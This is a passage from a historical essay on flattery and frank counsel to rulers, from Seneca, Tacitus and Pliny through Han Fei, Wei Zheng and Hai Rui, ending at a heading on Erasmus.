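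Seneca's example is Xerxes, the Persian king who invaded Greece in 480 BC. One courtier told Xerxes that the Greeks would run away at the news of war, and another that the sky was hardly wide enough for his army's spears. Only Demaratus, an exiled Spartan king, warned him that the army was too large for anyone to control and that three hundred men would hold it up at Thermopylae. Demaratus's speech predicts the battle too accurately to be genuine. After his defeat, Xerxes thanked Demaratus and offered him any reward, and Demaratus asked to drive into Sardis wearing the upright tiara that only kings wore. Seneca pities a nation in which the only man who told the king the truth was not honest with himself.

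Augustus, the first emperor, banished his daughter for her affairs and made the scandal public. He later regretted this and used to say that it would never have happened if Agrippa or Maecenas, his two closest advisers, had been alive. Seneca doubts that either man regularly told him the truth. He says that kings like to insult their living servants by praising dead ones, and that they credit people with frankness once there is no risk of hearing the truth from them.

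Seneca tells the adviser to say "what they will wish that they always had heard". This standard depends on the ruler's own later judgement, rather than on what he wants now or what the adviser thinks he ought to want. The second argument that Landauer found in the *Gorgias* similarly appeals to the ruler's later judgement. But nobody can know that judgement in advance, and a flatterer can also claim that the ruler will later be glad to have heard him.

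### Praise that nobody dares withhold

In *The Annals*, Tacitus describes how the Roman senate flattered Tiberius, who succeeded Augustus in AD 14. The senators guessed that Tiberius would ask them to give his son Drusus the powers of a tribune, and they had their compliments ready when he did. They voted for statues, altars, temples and arches. An old senator named Quintus Haterius earned only ridicule for proposing to display the day's decrees in gold letters, and Tiberius rejected the idea as contrary to Roman custom. Senators of every rank competed to make the most excessive proposals. According to tradition, Tiberius used to say "Oh, men made for slavery!" in Greek as he left the senate house.

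Tacitus disliked Tiberius and was writing about ninety years later, so the remark may not be authentic. His explanation of the senate's servility is more useful. He says the civil wars had killed the boldest men and that, under Augustus, the other nobles rose higher "the readier they were to be slaves" (*Annals*, Internet Classics Archive version). Aristotle had described the same selection of servile men at a tyrant's court. Tiberius inherited these senators, but he also allowed treason trials that gave them good reason to be afraid.

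Early in his reign, Tiberius announced during one such trial that he would vote openly. The senator Gnaeus Piso asked whether he would vote first or last. If Tiberius voted first, Piso could follow him, but if he voted last, Piso was afraid of disagreeing with him by accident. Senators who voted this way could only repeat the emperor's own opinion to him.

The same is true of praise. Suppose an emperor believes that a new law is as likely to be bad as good. If senators praise nine in ten good laws but only three in ten bad ones, their praise should raise his confidence that the law is good from 50 to 75 per cent. If fear makes them praise every law, his confidence should stay at 50 per cent. He cannot learn much from how warmly they speak either. Once everyone praises, a senator has to be extravagant to be noticed, so warmth mostly shows how ambitious or frightened the speaker is.

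Opposition could be just as empty. When Tiberius stopped the prosecution of a man who had melted down a silver statue of him, the lawyer Ateius Capito protested that the emperor had no right to take the decision away from the senate. Capito was demanding that a man stand trial for insulting the emperor, though he made it sound like a brave defence of the senate's freedom. Tacitus writes that Tiberius saw through it and kept to his decision. On another occasion, a senator proposed that the emperor should judge the character of anyone who wanted to govern a province. Tiberius refused because an emperor could not know everything and ought not to depend on other people's intrigues. He understood his position quite well but still had no way to get an honest opinion from the senate.

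### Pliny and praise as instruction

Decades of compulsory praise also made it difficult for speakers to give advice. Brunetta (2024), in *Laus Vera*, argues that the poets Statius and Martial presented the emperor Domitian as a perfect ruler who needed no advice, and that later writers of praise could hardly outdo them. The same words now sounded false even when they were true. Four years after Domitian's murder, Pliny the Younger faced this problem in the senate.

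On becoming consul, one of Rome's highest magistrates, Pliny the Younger thanked the emperor Trajan in a speech delivered on 1 September AD 100 and now known as the *Panegyricus*. Roche (2011), in *Pliny's thanksgiving*, notes that the senate had recommended this vote of thanks, so the speech was a duty of the office. Pliny later expanded it into a book and told a friend in a letter that he wanted to encourage Trajan with deserved praise and show later emperors how to win similar glory. He thought it was proper to tell an emperor what virtues he ought to have, but felt that it looked presumptuous. By praising a good emperor, he believed, he could give later ones a beacon to steer by without claiming to be anybody's superior.

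He was equally open about this in the speech. In *Pliny's Panegyricke*, Robert Stapylton's 1644 English translation, he tells the senators that a consul's thanks should show good princes what they do and bad princes what they ought to do. He praises Trajan for behaving as one citizen among others and for wanting to be loved as a father instead of feared as a master. When he describes Trajan's adoption by the previous emperor, Nerva, he adds as a general rule that a man who is to command everybody should be chosen from everybody, and that an emperor should not look for an heir only within his own house. Trajan had no son, so in praising the adoption Pliny was also advising him on how to choose his own successor.

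Pliny also says he need not worry that Trajan will take praise of his generosity as a hidden accusation of greed, or praise of his courage as one of cowardice. Evidently, even praise could get a speaker into trouble under a bad emperor, because the emperor might compare it with his real conduct.

Pliny's method is hard to classify. Kapust (2018), in *Flattery and the History of Political Thought*, distinguishes the moralistic view, which condemns all flattery as a vice, from strategic flattery, which a weaker person may use for protection or to do some good. In Tillyris's summary of the argument (2018, *Review of Flattery and the history of political thought*), we have to ask what the flattery does, who is using it and why. Plutarch would have asked only what it does and why, because he was writing for the patron and saw no reason to sympathise with the flatterer. If Pliny meant to improve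 emperors, he was not a flatterer in the usual sense, although he used a flatterer's methods.

Tillyris objects that Kapust's examples are poor evidence for flattery as a weapon of the weak. Pliny was a rich senator at the height of his career, and a slave or an outcast would have needed protection much more. Kapust himself argues that speeches like Pliny's helped make one-man rule acceptable, because they described the emperor and senators as friends who did not flatter each other. So Trajan had every reason to enjoy hearing Pliny announce that people could now speak freely.

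Pliny knew how narrow his choices were. In a letter that appears in The Historian's Hut's *Pliny the Younger's Speak For Itself Speech Advice* (2023), he advises another incoming consul to avoid anything that looks like flattery, as he had done himself. He adds that he had not been trying to show independence. He understood Trajan and saw that the best compliment would be to propose nothing that seemed compulsory, so even his restraint was a way of pleasing the emperor.

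The main objection to this kind of instruction is that the ruler may hear only the praise. If he is told that he is already merciful, he may see nothing to change. The problem is older than Pliny. Tom Stevenson, in a chapter of Perret and Péquignot's *A Critical Companion to the 'Mirrors for Princes' Literature* (2023), notes that Isocrates ended a speech in praise of Nicocles' father by urging Nicocles to live up to him, which Nicocles could do simply by carrying on as he was. Dominik's *Reading Pliny's Panegyricus Within the Context of Late Antiquity and the Early Modern Period* argues that readers annoyed by Pliny's flattery have missed possible criticism and warnings in the speech. That may be right, but a busy emperor could miss them too.

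Pliny's best defence is that he was also speaking to the senators and to future emperors. When a ruler accepts praise in public for consulting the senate, everyone present learns what to expect of him, and he will look worse if he stops. Later events give this defence only modest support. The historian Eutropius reports that in the fourth century the senate was still greeting new emperors with the wish that they be luckier than Augustus and better than Trajan. By then it had used the formula for good and bad emperors alike. Stapylton quoted the wish when he dedicated his translation to Prince Charles, the heir to the English throne, in the middle of the Civil War. He offered Trajan as a model but also assured the prince that he had already outgrown Trajan.

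### Books that kings could read alone

Seneca opened *On Clemency*, which he wrote for Nero, by saying that he would serve as a kind of mirror and show the emperor to himself. A mirror for princes is a book that teaches a ruler how to govern and behave. According to Perret and Péquignot, a Latin title meaning "mirror of kings" first appears in a work by Godfrey of Viterbo in 1183, and German historians established the general term at the beginning of the twentieth century. Scholars disagree about whether the term covers only separate books written to teach a king his virtues and duties, or also letters, sermons, poems and speeches such as Pliny's.

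The usual mirror covers justice, self-control, generosity, war, the choice of ministers and the danger of flatterers, with examples from history or scripture. Many of these books repeat one another, and they focus more on the ruler's character than on institutions, partly because few kings answered to an institution that could correct them. Hellenistic philosophers had defined kingship as rule without accountability and relied on the king's virtue to make it tolerable, and many later writers took much the same approach. Writers produced mirrors across medieval Europe, Byzantium and the Islamic world. Tang China had its own manual of government, and Erasmus was still writing in the genre in the sixteenth century.

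The best-known argument for such books comes from Demetrius of Phalerum, an exiled Athenian statesman. According to Plutarch, he advised King Ptolemy of Egypt to buy and read books about kingship, because they contained what a king's friends did not dare to tell him. A king can punish a friend for frank advice, but he gains little by punishing a book. He can also read it alone, with no audience to defend himself in front of, and its author may be long dead and have nothing to gain from him. Demetrius himself suffered for advising a king. According to Diogenes Laertius, he urged the first Ptolemy to leave the throne to a different son from the one who inherited it. The new king kept Demetrius under guard, and Demetrius died of a snake bite.

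A king can, however, leave a book unopened, or read it and decide that it describes somebody else. Books are also less useful for particular decisions. *Counsel amidst Uncertainty* (Lavallée, 2022) starts from Thomas Aquinas's statement that counsel is an inquiry into uncertain things, and medieval writers valued counsel most when the right course was unclear. A king can learn from a book that unnecessary wars are wicked, but not whether his neighbour is about to attack. He needs people to advise him on that, so the better mirrors give a good deal of space to those around the king.

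### Slander, companions and access to the king

*Kalila wa-Dimna* is a collection of animal fables from India that the Persian secretary Ibn al-Muqaffa translated into Arabic in the eighth century. In its main story, a lion king hears a terrible bellowing and tries to hide his fear. An ambitious jackal named Dimna discovers that the noise comes from an ox and brings it to court. The lion comes to prefer the ox's advice to everyone else's, and Dimna becomes jealous. He tells the lion that the ox is plotting to overthrow him, and tells the ox that the lion means to eat him.

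The lion considers telling the ox what he has heard and sending him away. Dimna talks him out of it because he knows one conversation would expose the lie. He then tells each animal what signs of hostility to look for in the other. When they meet, both are frightened and tense, each takes the other's tension as proof, and the lion kills his friend. Plutarch had described how Alexander lost his best men to slander, but he had not explained how a sensible king could believe it. Here the king does check the accusation, but with a test that the accuser designed and that would give the same result whether or not the ox was guilty.

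In the Sanskrit version, the jackal goes unpunished for causing the ox's death. The Arabic version adds a trial at which witnesses who overheard him testify, and the lion has him put to death. Because the fable is about a lion, a king can consider all this without anyone calling him gullible. In a preface by a later writer, the philosopher Bidpai tells the tyrant Dabshalim his faults to his face, and the king sentences him to death, then sends him to prison instead. When the king repents and asks for a book, Bidpai presents his advice as stories about animals. Ibn al-Muqaffa, who wrote the Arabic version, also wrote to the caliph directly about the army and the court. The governor of Basra had him killed at a young age, for reasons that historians still dispute.

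Nizam al-Mulk, vizier (chief minister) to two Seljuk sultans for about thirty years, tried to reduce such dangers by controlling who did what at court. In his *Book of Government*, which he wrote in Persian for Sultan Malik-Shah shortly before his murder in 1092, he says that a king needs boon companions to drink, hunt and play chess with. No one should be both a boon companion and an official. An official ought to fear the king, and if he is also the king's friend, he will feel free to oppress the people. A companion ought to be at ease, or the king will get no pleasure from him. The king may consult his companions about feasts and games, but he should consult the vizier and experienced men about war, taxes and punishments.

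Nizam al-Mulk expects a companion to applaud whatever the king does and never to ask him why he did it. Plutarch would call this man a flatterer, but under this arrangement he does much less harm, because everyone knows that his job is to please and that his applause is not advice. Keeping companions and officials separate also makes people more willing to report an official, since he does not drink with the king every night. But Nizam al-Mulk also values companions for the gossip they bring, and a man who spends every evening with the king can slander a minister as easily as Dimna slandered the ox. Officials who live in fear may also keep bad news to themselves.

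His other remedy was for the king to sit twice a week and hear his subjects' complaints without any intermediary. He tells of a king who was hard of hearing and suspected that his attendants did not repeat complaints accurately. The king ordered everyone with a grievance to wear red and rode out on an elephant so that he could pick them out himself. As a vizier, Nizam al-Mulk was recommending a check on people like himself, which gives his advice some weight.

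### Tyrants and bridles

John of Salisbury, an English cleric in the service of the archbishop of Canterbury, asked whether every ruler deserves frankness. He finished his *Policraticus* in 1159 and dedicated it to Thomas Becket, then chancellor to King Henry II. In book 3, he discusses self-knowledge and then attacks flatterers, whom he calls enemies of all virtue because they blind the people they talk to. Near the end of the book, he says that it is wrong to flatter a friend but lawful to flatter a tyrant, because it is lawful to flatter anyone whom it is lawful to kill. He considers a tyrant a public enemy because the tyrant has seized the sword for himself and uses it against the laws.

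So John treats frankness as something owed within a relationship, and a tyrant has ended the relationship. In book 8, he cites the biblical heroine Judith, who charmed the enemy general Holofernes before she cut off his head. But he rules out poison, forbids anyone who has sworn loyalty to the tyrant to kill him, and says that the safest remedy is prayer. Jan van Laarhoven argued in 1984 that John never meant to recommend tyrannicide, and Cary Nederman replied in 1988 that John considered it a duty. On either reading, the rule about flattery is risky, because each courtier has to decide for himself whether his king is a tyrant, and one who wants to flatter for gain can always decide that the king is. The rule also gives a king reason to doubt that compliments at court mean he is safe.

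John had already spent some time in disgrace with Henry II, and for parts of his book he found a safer authority, an ancient writer whom no king could exile. He bases his comparison of the kingdom to a human body on a letter that he says Plutarch wrote to Trajan. Nobody else has found this letter, and most scholars think John invented it. In it, "Plutarch" worries that people will blame him if Trajan rules badly, as they blamed Seneca for Nero.

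Thomas Hoccleve was in a weaker position, as a clerk in the office of the privy seal, which issued many of the English king's orders. In about 1411 he wrote a long poem, *The Regiment of Princes*, for the future Henry V. He compares counsel to a bridle that keeps a horse from falling. A king is only one man, he says, and however clever he is, he will sometimes make mistakes that good advice could prevent. The comparison reverses Carneades' joke about princes and horses by making the king the horse.

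According to a passage in the thirteenth-century English law book known as *Bracton*, the king's earls and barons ought to put a bridle on him if he rules without law. Hoccleve does not go that far. His prince chooses his counsellors and can ignore them, so they restrain him only as long as he lets them. Hoccleve also needed the prince's help to get his salary, which was badly in arrears, and he says so in the poem. He tells the prince that he, the prince, has surely read the three books on which the poem is based and may just want something to pass the evening. Judith Ferster, in *Fictions of Advice* (1996), argues that English writers used the familiar commonplaces of advice books as cover for criticism of current politics. The cover worked because the prince could take the same lines as harmless platitudes.

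### Blaming the counsellors

Subjects who wanted to complain more loudly usually said that evil counsellors had misled the king. This let them oppose his policies while declaring their loyalty, which mattered because open opposition could count as treason. It also let the king change course without admitting a mistake. In 1311, a group of English lords forced Edward II to accept the Ordinances, a set of reforms that exiled his favourite, Piers Gaveston, for leading him astray and advising him badly. When Gaveston came back, some of the lords killed him.

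Blaming the king's advisers instead of the king was sometimes fair. During the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, the rebels declared for King Richard and the commons, and killed the chancellor and the treasurer, whom they blamed for a hated tax. Richard II was fourteen, and other people were governing for him. With an adult king, the accusation was often a polite fiction. Edward II had chosen Gaveston himself and fought hard to keep him. As Plutarch would have expected, Edward found new favourites after Gaveston's death, the Despensers, and the same quarrels began again.

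The convention made it harder to know who had made a decision. A minister could be killed for a policy he had argued against in private, and he could not defend himself without accusing the king. Chroniclers repeated the charges, so historians still have trouble separating a king's wishes from his advisers' influence. The convention also gave counsellors the same reason to be cautious that speakers in the Athenian assembly had. And it implied, as a flatterer would, that the king's own judgement was sound and that his only fault was trusting the wrong people.

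The fiction that the king was never to blame did help make ministers answerable for what they did in his name. Somebody else had to be blamed, and in 1376 the English parliament began to try royal ministers by impeachment, although this did nothing to correct the king. The lords who removed Edward II in 1327 had abandoned the fiction. In their articles against him, they still said that he had let others govern him with evil counsel, but they counted this as his own fault and added that he had refused to listen when wiser men asked him to put it right.

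## Remonstrance with rulers in imperial China

The lords who removed Edward II counted it against him that he had refused to listen to wiser men. More than fifteen hundred years earlier, Chinese thinkers had gone further, holding that a minister who saw his ruler going wrong had a duty to object and failed him by keeping quiet. Historians writing in English call this duty remonstrance. Andrew and LaFleur explain in *Remonstrance* that an official or a child should guide and even criticise a superior when necessary, whatever the risk, but with ceremony and deference. One dictionary they quote defines it as "straight words to awaken people", which they take to mean that the official reminds a ruler of principles he already knows. Socrates had a harder task in the *Gorgias*, since he had to persuade people that they did not know what was good for them.

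### Objecting as a form of loyalty

In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a short book from around the fourth century BC, a disciple asks Confucius whether a son who obeys all his father's commands is a good son. "What kind of talk is this!" Confucius answers, twice. He then says how many objectors a man in power needs (*Filial Piety in Relation to Reproof and Remonstrance*, Chinese Text Project). The Son of Heaven, meaning the king, once had seven ministers who would argue with him, and so kept his realm even when he had lost the right way. A feudal lord needed five and a great officer three. Confucius relies on such people to tell a ruler when he is wrong, rather than on the ruler being good.

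In the third century BC, the philosopher Xunzi put the principle more sharply, saying that one should follow the Way (the right course of conduct) and not the ruler. In *Way of the Son*, a chapter of the *Xunzi* (Chinese Text Project), Duke Ai of Lu asks Confucius three times whether a minister who obeys his ruler is loyal. Confucius doesn't answer him, but hurries out and tells a student that it depends on why the minister obeys. The story is a little awkward as a lesson in remonstrance, because the duke never hears the answer.

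In another chapter, "The Way of Ministers", Xunzi classified ministers by whether they obey and whether the ruler benefits. A minister who obeys an order is compliant if it benefits the ruler and a flatterer if it harms him. A minister who disobeys is loyal if this benefits the ruler and a usurper if it harms him. Xunzi added a fifth type, the minister who cares about neither the ruler's honour nor the state and only wants to keep his salary, and called him a thief. On this scheme, a minister who carries out a harmful order is a flatterer even if he never praises the ruler.

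Xunzi ranks remonstrance below two other kinds of loyalty. The most loyal minister changes the ruler by his own virtue, and the next best makes up for the ruler's faults. The least loyal of the three angers the ruler by using the truth to condemn a mistake. Xunzi's example is Wu Zixu, whose king ignored his warnings and made him kill himself. Xunzi also thought that a violent ruler would not tolerate open contradiction, and that his ministers should quietly repair what they could.

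The weak point in Xunzi's account is that the minister himself judges what "benefits" the ruler. Pines notes in *Envisioning Eternal Empire*, a history of political thought in the centuries before China's unification in 221 BC, that this suited the educated men who served as ministers, because they also defined the Way. A ruler could gain from having intelligent servants instead of yes-men, but a minister could also use lofty principles to hide his ambition. In 316 BC a king of Yan who admired worthy men offered his throne to his minister Zizhi, who took it and brought the state close to ruin.

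Before China was unified, a minister whose ruler ignored him could leave. Confucius said that a great minister serves according to the Way and stops when he cannot. Mencius, his most famous follower, said that if a ruler treats his ministers as mud and weeds, they will treat him as an enemy. He told a king that a minister who went abroad should keep his lands for three years in case he came back. Several rival states wanted talented men, and Pines argues that rulers put up with such affronts for fear of losing ministers to a competitor. Mencius also said that ministers of the royal family could depose a king who repeatedly ignored them. After the king of Qin conquered the other states and became the first emperor, a minister still had a duty to object but had no other court to go to. In the fourteenth century, the founder of the Ming dynasty had scholars cut the passage about mud and weeds,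 and more than eighty others, from the official text of Mencius.

### Han Fei on reading the ruler's mind

Xunzi's student Han Fei disagreed with nearly all of this. He was a prince of the small state of Han and the best writer among the Legalists, who wanted rulers to govern through strict laws and punishments and had no faith in anybody's virtue. Watson writes in *Han Feizi* that Han Fei stuttered badly, sent his king letters of remonstrance that the king ignored, and wrote a book instead. Han Fei says a good minister serves his ruler as a hand serves the body, and awaits orders without asking whether they are right. He does not consider ministers loyal if they defy their sovereign "or oppose him with strong censure".

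Han Fei describes the problem of advising a king in "The Difficulties of Persuasion", a chapter of the *Han Feizi*. He says the hard part is knowing the ruler's mind and fitting one's words to it, rather than knowing enough or daring to speak. A ruler who wants a name for virtue will despise an adviser who talks about profit, and one who wants profit will think an adviser who talks about virtue a fool. The worst case is a ruler who wants profit but claims to want virtue. If the adviser talks about virtue, this ruler will pretend to listen and then drop him. If the adviser talks about profit, the ruler will secretly take the advice and openly reject him.

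An adviser who is right may still be punished or distrusted. Duke Wu of Zheng planned to attack the state of Hu. To put Hu off its guard, he married his daughter to its ruler, then asked his ministers which state to invade. When one of them said Hu, the duke had him executed for suggesting war on a brother state. Hu relaxed its defences, and the duke conquered it. In another story, rain brings down a rich man's wall, and both his son and an old neighbour warn him about thieves. Thieves come that night, and the family praises the son's wisdom but suspects the neighbour.

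The same act can please a ruler at one time and offend him later. Han Fei tells of Mi Zixia, a favourite of the ruler of Wei. When his mother fell ill, Mi Zixia forged an order to take the ruler's carriage, a crime punished by cutting off the feet, and the ruler admired him as a devoted son. Another time, he found a peach sweet and gave the ruler the uneaten half, and the ruler was touched that Mi Zixia had put him before his own appetite. After Mi Zixia's looks faded and he got into trouble, the ruler held both acts against him. Han Fei concludes that an adviser must find out whether the ruler loves or hates him before speaking. He compares a ruler to a dragon that a man can tame and ride, but that kills anyone who brushes against the backward-curling scales under its throat.

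Plutarch also cared about timing, but he wanted the frank friend to cause pain when it would help, while Han Fei's adviser tries to cause none. If the ruler has a mean desire that he cannot restrain, the adviser points out whatever is admirable in it. He offers several similar proposals so that the ruler can think of the right one himself, and pretends not to notice. Only after years of favour can he argue openly about right and wrong. In Han Fei's story of the sage Yi Yin, as translated in CNRS's *Difficulties in the way of persuasion*, Yi Yin spoke to a wise king seventy times without success and had to become his cook to get a hearing. Han Fei does not discuss the danger that an adviser who spends years excusing a ruler's desires may have strengthened them by the time he is safe enough to object.

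### A ruler who hides his wishes

Han Fei wrote most of his book for the ruler, and in those parts he treats such skilful advisers as a threat. His chapter "The Eight Villainies" lists the ways ministers get control of a king: through his lovers, his attendants, his relatives, his expensive pleasures, the gratitude of the people, hired speakers, armed followers and foreign powers. The attendants, whom Han Fei says ministers pay, cry "Yes, yes!" before the king has given an order and watch his face to learn what he wants. The flatterer may therefore have no request of his own, and a king who looked only for the flatterer's motives would miss the minister paying him.

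Han Fei advises rulers to hide their likes and dislikes so that flatterers cannot exploit them. King Ling of Chu liked slim waists, and his state filled with people who had half-starved themselves. Duke Huan of Qi liked unusual food, and his cook Yiya served him the steamed head of his own son. When the duke later considered Yiya for high office, his old minister Guan Zhong asked how a man who did not love his son could love his duke. Guan Zhong treated an extravagant sacrifice, usually taken as proof of loyalty, as a reason for distrust. The duke ignored the warning. He gave power to another favourite, who had castrated himself to run the harem, and died a prisoner in his own palace.

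A ruler who follows Han Fei's advice hides his likes and dislikes. If he says he is thinking of attacking a neighbour, his ministers will report that the neighbour is weak. If he says nothing, they do not know which answer will please him, so each has to put forward his own proposal. The ruler gives each minister a task that matches his proposal, then compares the result with what the minister promised. He rewards the minister if the two match and punishes him if they differ, even if he achieved more than he promised, since otherwise everybody would promise too little. When Marquis Zhao of Han fell asleep drunk and the keeper of his hat covered him with a robe, the marquis punished the keeper of the robe for neglecting his job and the keeper of the hat for doing somebody else's.

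Han Fei's system deals with one cause of flattery quite well. A minister cannot repeat an opinion he doesn't know, and he has a reason to care whether his advice will work. But Tiberius was also hard to read, and his senators guessed at his wishes or waited for him to vote. When a ruler who can kill people stays silent, they become cautious as well as independent. A minister under Han Fei's system would be wise to propose only what he is sure to deliver and to ignore any disaster he notices outside his own department.

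The ruler also needs someone to tell him the results. Pines (2013), in *Submerged by Absolute Power*, finds no clear answer in Han Fei's book as to who could do this, apart from the ministers Han Fei has taught the ruler to distrust. Pines thinks Han Fei expected most kings to be mediocre and wanted laws and procedures to leave them little to decide. He quotes the sinologist A. C. Graham, who said that such a ruler had no functions beyond those of "an elementary computer". Han Fei may also have exaggerated the danger from subordinates that he used to justify this system. By one count that Pines cites, subordinates murdered only six rulers in the two centuries or so before unification, compared with more than fifty in the preceding period.

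The political scientist Moody, in *with the Boss, Your Spouse, Your Lover*, finds a deeper contradiction. Han Fei's system works only if nobody can manipulate the ruler, but rulers have desires like everyone else, so a good official has to manipulate him into following the system. A king who never shows what he wants also gives his ministers no chance to improve him by telling him that he should not want it. Han Fei would probably have accepted this, since he did not think anyone could improve a king's character and preferred to make it irrelevant.

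The king of Qin admired Han Fei's writings and welcomed him when he came as an envoy in 234 BC. Li Si, a minister who had studied with Han Fei, warned the king that a prince of Han would always be loyal to Han. Han Fei's book advised rulers to trust nobody. The king applied this advice to Han Fei but trusted Li Si, and he handed Han Fei over for investigation. Li Si sent Han Fei poison in prison. Watson says the king later regretted his decision.

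### Wei Zheng and Emperor Taizong

The most famous Chinese ruler to invite criticism was Taizong, the second emperor of the Tang dynasty, who reigned from 626 to 649. He came to power by killing two of his brothers, including the crown prince, and forcing his father from the throne. Wei Zheng had worked for the crown prince and had urged him to get rid of Taizong first. When Taizong demanded an explanation, Wei replied that if the crown prince had listened, he would still be alive. Taizong made Wei a remonstrance official.

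In the early eighth century, the historian Wu Jing collected their conversations in the *Essentials of Governance* to instruct later emperors. Many of Wei's objections were practical. When Taizong wanted to draft tall boys under the normal age for military service, Wei repeatedly refused to sign the order. He said that a man who drains a pond will catch every fish but have none the next year, and he listed promises that Taizong had already broken. Taizong withdrew the order and gave him a gold jar. In 632, officials urged the emperor to perform a grand sacrifice at Mount Tai, which would have announced to Heaven that his reign was a success. Wei compared the country to a man just recovering from ten years of illness who is asked to carry a sack of rice thirty miles a day. Taizong gave up the plan, partly because of floods in the region.

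Taizong did the opposite of what Han Fei recommended. He knew that his stern looks frightened officials, so he tried to look friendly when they came to report. He also let remonstrance officials attend when his chief ministers discussed policy, so that they could object before he had committed himself. But he did not always enjoy being criticised. According to a later history, he once came back from court swearing to kill a minister he called "that country bumpkin". His wife put on her formal robes and congratulated him, saying that only an enlightened ruler could have such an honest minister. She won him over by presenting his humiliation as a compliment, a method Pliny would have recognised.

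Wei also commented on how well the emperor took criticism. In the 630s he told Taizong that at the beginning of the reign Taizong had been afraid people would not object, and had encouraged them to. A few years later, Wei said, the emperor had listened gladly, but now he forced himself to listen and looked annoyed. This was probably the most useful thing Wei told him, since an emperor who believes he listens well is unlikely to notice when he no longer does.

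When Wei died in 643, Taizong said that a man can use bronze as a mirror to straighten his clothes, the past as a mirror to understand the rise and fall of states, and another person as a mirror to see his own mistakes, and that he had now lost one of his three mirrors. He composed the inscription for Wei's monument himself and promised a princess to Wei's son. Within months, two men whom Wei had recommended were in disgrace, one of them for plotting with the crown prince, and Taizong began to suspect that Wei had been building a faction. He also heard that Wei had shown copies of his remonstrances to the official who kept the court diary. He cancelled the marriage and had the monument knocked down. In 645, after heavy losses in a failed campaign in Korea, he said that Wei would have stopped him from going, and had the monument put up again.

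After the Korean campaign, Taizong said that Wei Zheng would have stopped him from going if he had still been alive. Seneca would have been suspicious of this remark, because he thought kings praised dead advisers to insult living ones. Another minister, Chu Suiliang, had argued against the war and Taizong had gone anyway, so Wei might not have stopped him either.

Wei's offence with the diary suggests how much the record mattered to both men. Taizong had a strong reason to want a reputation for accepting criticism, which could help offset the murder of his brothers. He asked to see what the court historians were writing about him, although custom forbade it. Chu Suiliang, who kept the diary, refused. Taizong later obtained a version of the official record and told the historians to rewrite its account to present the murders as a service to the state. Wei wanted posterity to know what he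 had said, and Wu Jing wanted a model to hold up to the emperors of his own time. Stories in which Wei is rude don't prove that the record is honest, because his rudeness makes Taizong look more patient.

The dialogues are therefore weak evidence of anyone's exact words, but better evidence that Taizong changed some of his decisions. The smashed monument, which did not help his reputation, shows that his patience with Wei depended on believing that Wei had no aims of his own.

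### Offices for objecting, and why officials kept silent

Besides Wei, Taizong had the Tang government's remonstrance officials, whose job was to criticise the emperor's decisions and conduct. A separate body, the censorate, watched other officials and reported their crimes. Later in the seventh century the court added junior posts, titled Reminder and Omissioner, for pointing out what the emperor had overlooked. The poet Bai Juyi, who became a Reminder in 808, explained why the rank was so low. He wrote that men in high positions love their positions and keep quiet, so the court gave this work to people who did not yet have much to lose.

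An office of this kind makes an objection less of a personal affront, since the emperor pays the official to object, and it makes silence more noticeable. Plutarch's frank friend had only his affection for the patron to justify him, and Hoccleve, the English clerk, had no standing at all. But the emperor still appointed, promoted and dismissed his official critics. Under the Song dynasty, from 960, remonstrance officials and censors spent much of their effort attacking chief ministers, which was safer than attacking the emperor and sometimes suited him. The Ming founder abolished the separate remonstrance posts, and the duty passed to censors and to supervising secretaries, who could send a faulty edict back for correction.

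Taizong once asked Wei why his officials had stopped speaking up. Wei said that timid men were loyal but could not bring themselves to speak, men who did not know the emperor well feared he would not trust them, and men who valued their salaries were afraid of losing them. Only the last group fits Xunzi's description of a thief. A promise not to punish anybody might reassure some of these officials, but it would do little for those who expected the emperor not to trust them.

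Many emperors made no such promise. In the first century BC, Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty made the historian Sima Qian choose between death and castration for defending a defeated general. He chose castration so that he could finish his history. Andrew and LaFleur note that an official who remonstrated could endanger his family and associates as well as himself, and that Chinese had a phrase for risking one's life this way. They also observe that many officials sought safety because punishment was nearly certain. In 1524 the Ming emperor Jiajing had well over a hundred officials beaten at court, at least sixteen of them fatally, for protesting about the honours he wanted for his late father.

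### Hai Rui's memorial

Hai Rui knew about those beatings when he wrote to the same emperor in 1566. He was a minor official in the Ministry of Revenue, and criticising the emperor was not his job. Jiajing had not held regular court audiences for more than twenty years, and spent his time on Daoist rituals and drugs meant to make him immortal. Hai Rui told him that he neglected his government, wasted the country's money on temples, and kept away from his sons. He reported that people punned on the name of the reign, saying it meant that every house was bare, and wrote that the empire had long thought the emperor in the wrong. He also asked why Jiajing expected the secrets of long life to work for him when the priest who had taught him them was dead.

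Jiajing threw the memorial on the floor and ordered his attendants to seize Hai Rui before he could escape. A eunuch told him that Hai Rui did not intend to escape. He had bought a coffin and said goodbye to his family, and his servants had already run away. The emperor picked up the memorial and reread it several times. He compared Hai Rui to Bi Gan, a legendary minister whom a tyrant killed for his honesty, but added that he was not that tyrant. He told his chief minister that what Hai Rui said was true, but that he himself had been ill too long to return to work. He eventually imprisoned Hai Rui, who remained under threat of execution until the emperor died early in 1567. When a jailer brought him the news, Hai Rui wept until he collapsed.

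Hai Rui had broken almost every rule that Han Fei and Plutarch laid down, but the coffin probably saved him. The Jiajing emperor suspected everyone of wanting something, yet he could find no such motive in a man who had prepared for his own funeral. Foucault similarly thought that a speaker's risk showed his sincerity. Jiajing accepted that the criticism was true but changed nothing. He was at the end of a reign of more than forty years, during which officials with better access had mostly gone along with him.

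Later rulers liked the story unless they thought it was about them. In 1959 Mao Zedong encouraged people to learn from Hai Rui's courage, and the historian Wu Han, a deputy mayor of Beijing, wrote a play about Hai Rui. In 1965 a newspaper article that Mao had approved attacked the play, and Mao came to treat the play as a defence of a minister he had dismissed for criticising his economic policy. Wu Han died in prison in 1969. In 2016 the website of the Communist Party's discipline commission published an essay whose title means that a thousand yes-men are worth less than one honest adviser. The essay praised Taizong for listening to Wei Zheng.

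## Renaissance humanists on serving and correcting a prince

The Jiajing emperor admitted that Hai Rui's criticism was true and went on as before. Fifty years earlier, scholars in Europe had been arguing about whether advice can help a ruler who hears the truth but does not care enough to act on it. They were humanists, which then meant people who studied and taught Greek and Roman literature, and many wanted posts at court. The most famous was Desiderius Erasmus, a Dutch priest. In 1513 he translated Plutarch's essay on flatterers for the young Henry VIII of England. In 1516 he reprinted it with his new book, *The Education of a Christian Prince*, which he dedicated to the sixteen-year-old Charles of Habsburg, later the emperor Charles V.

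### Erasmus and the tutor

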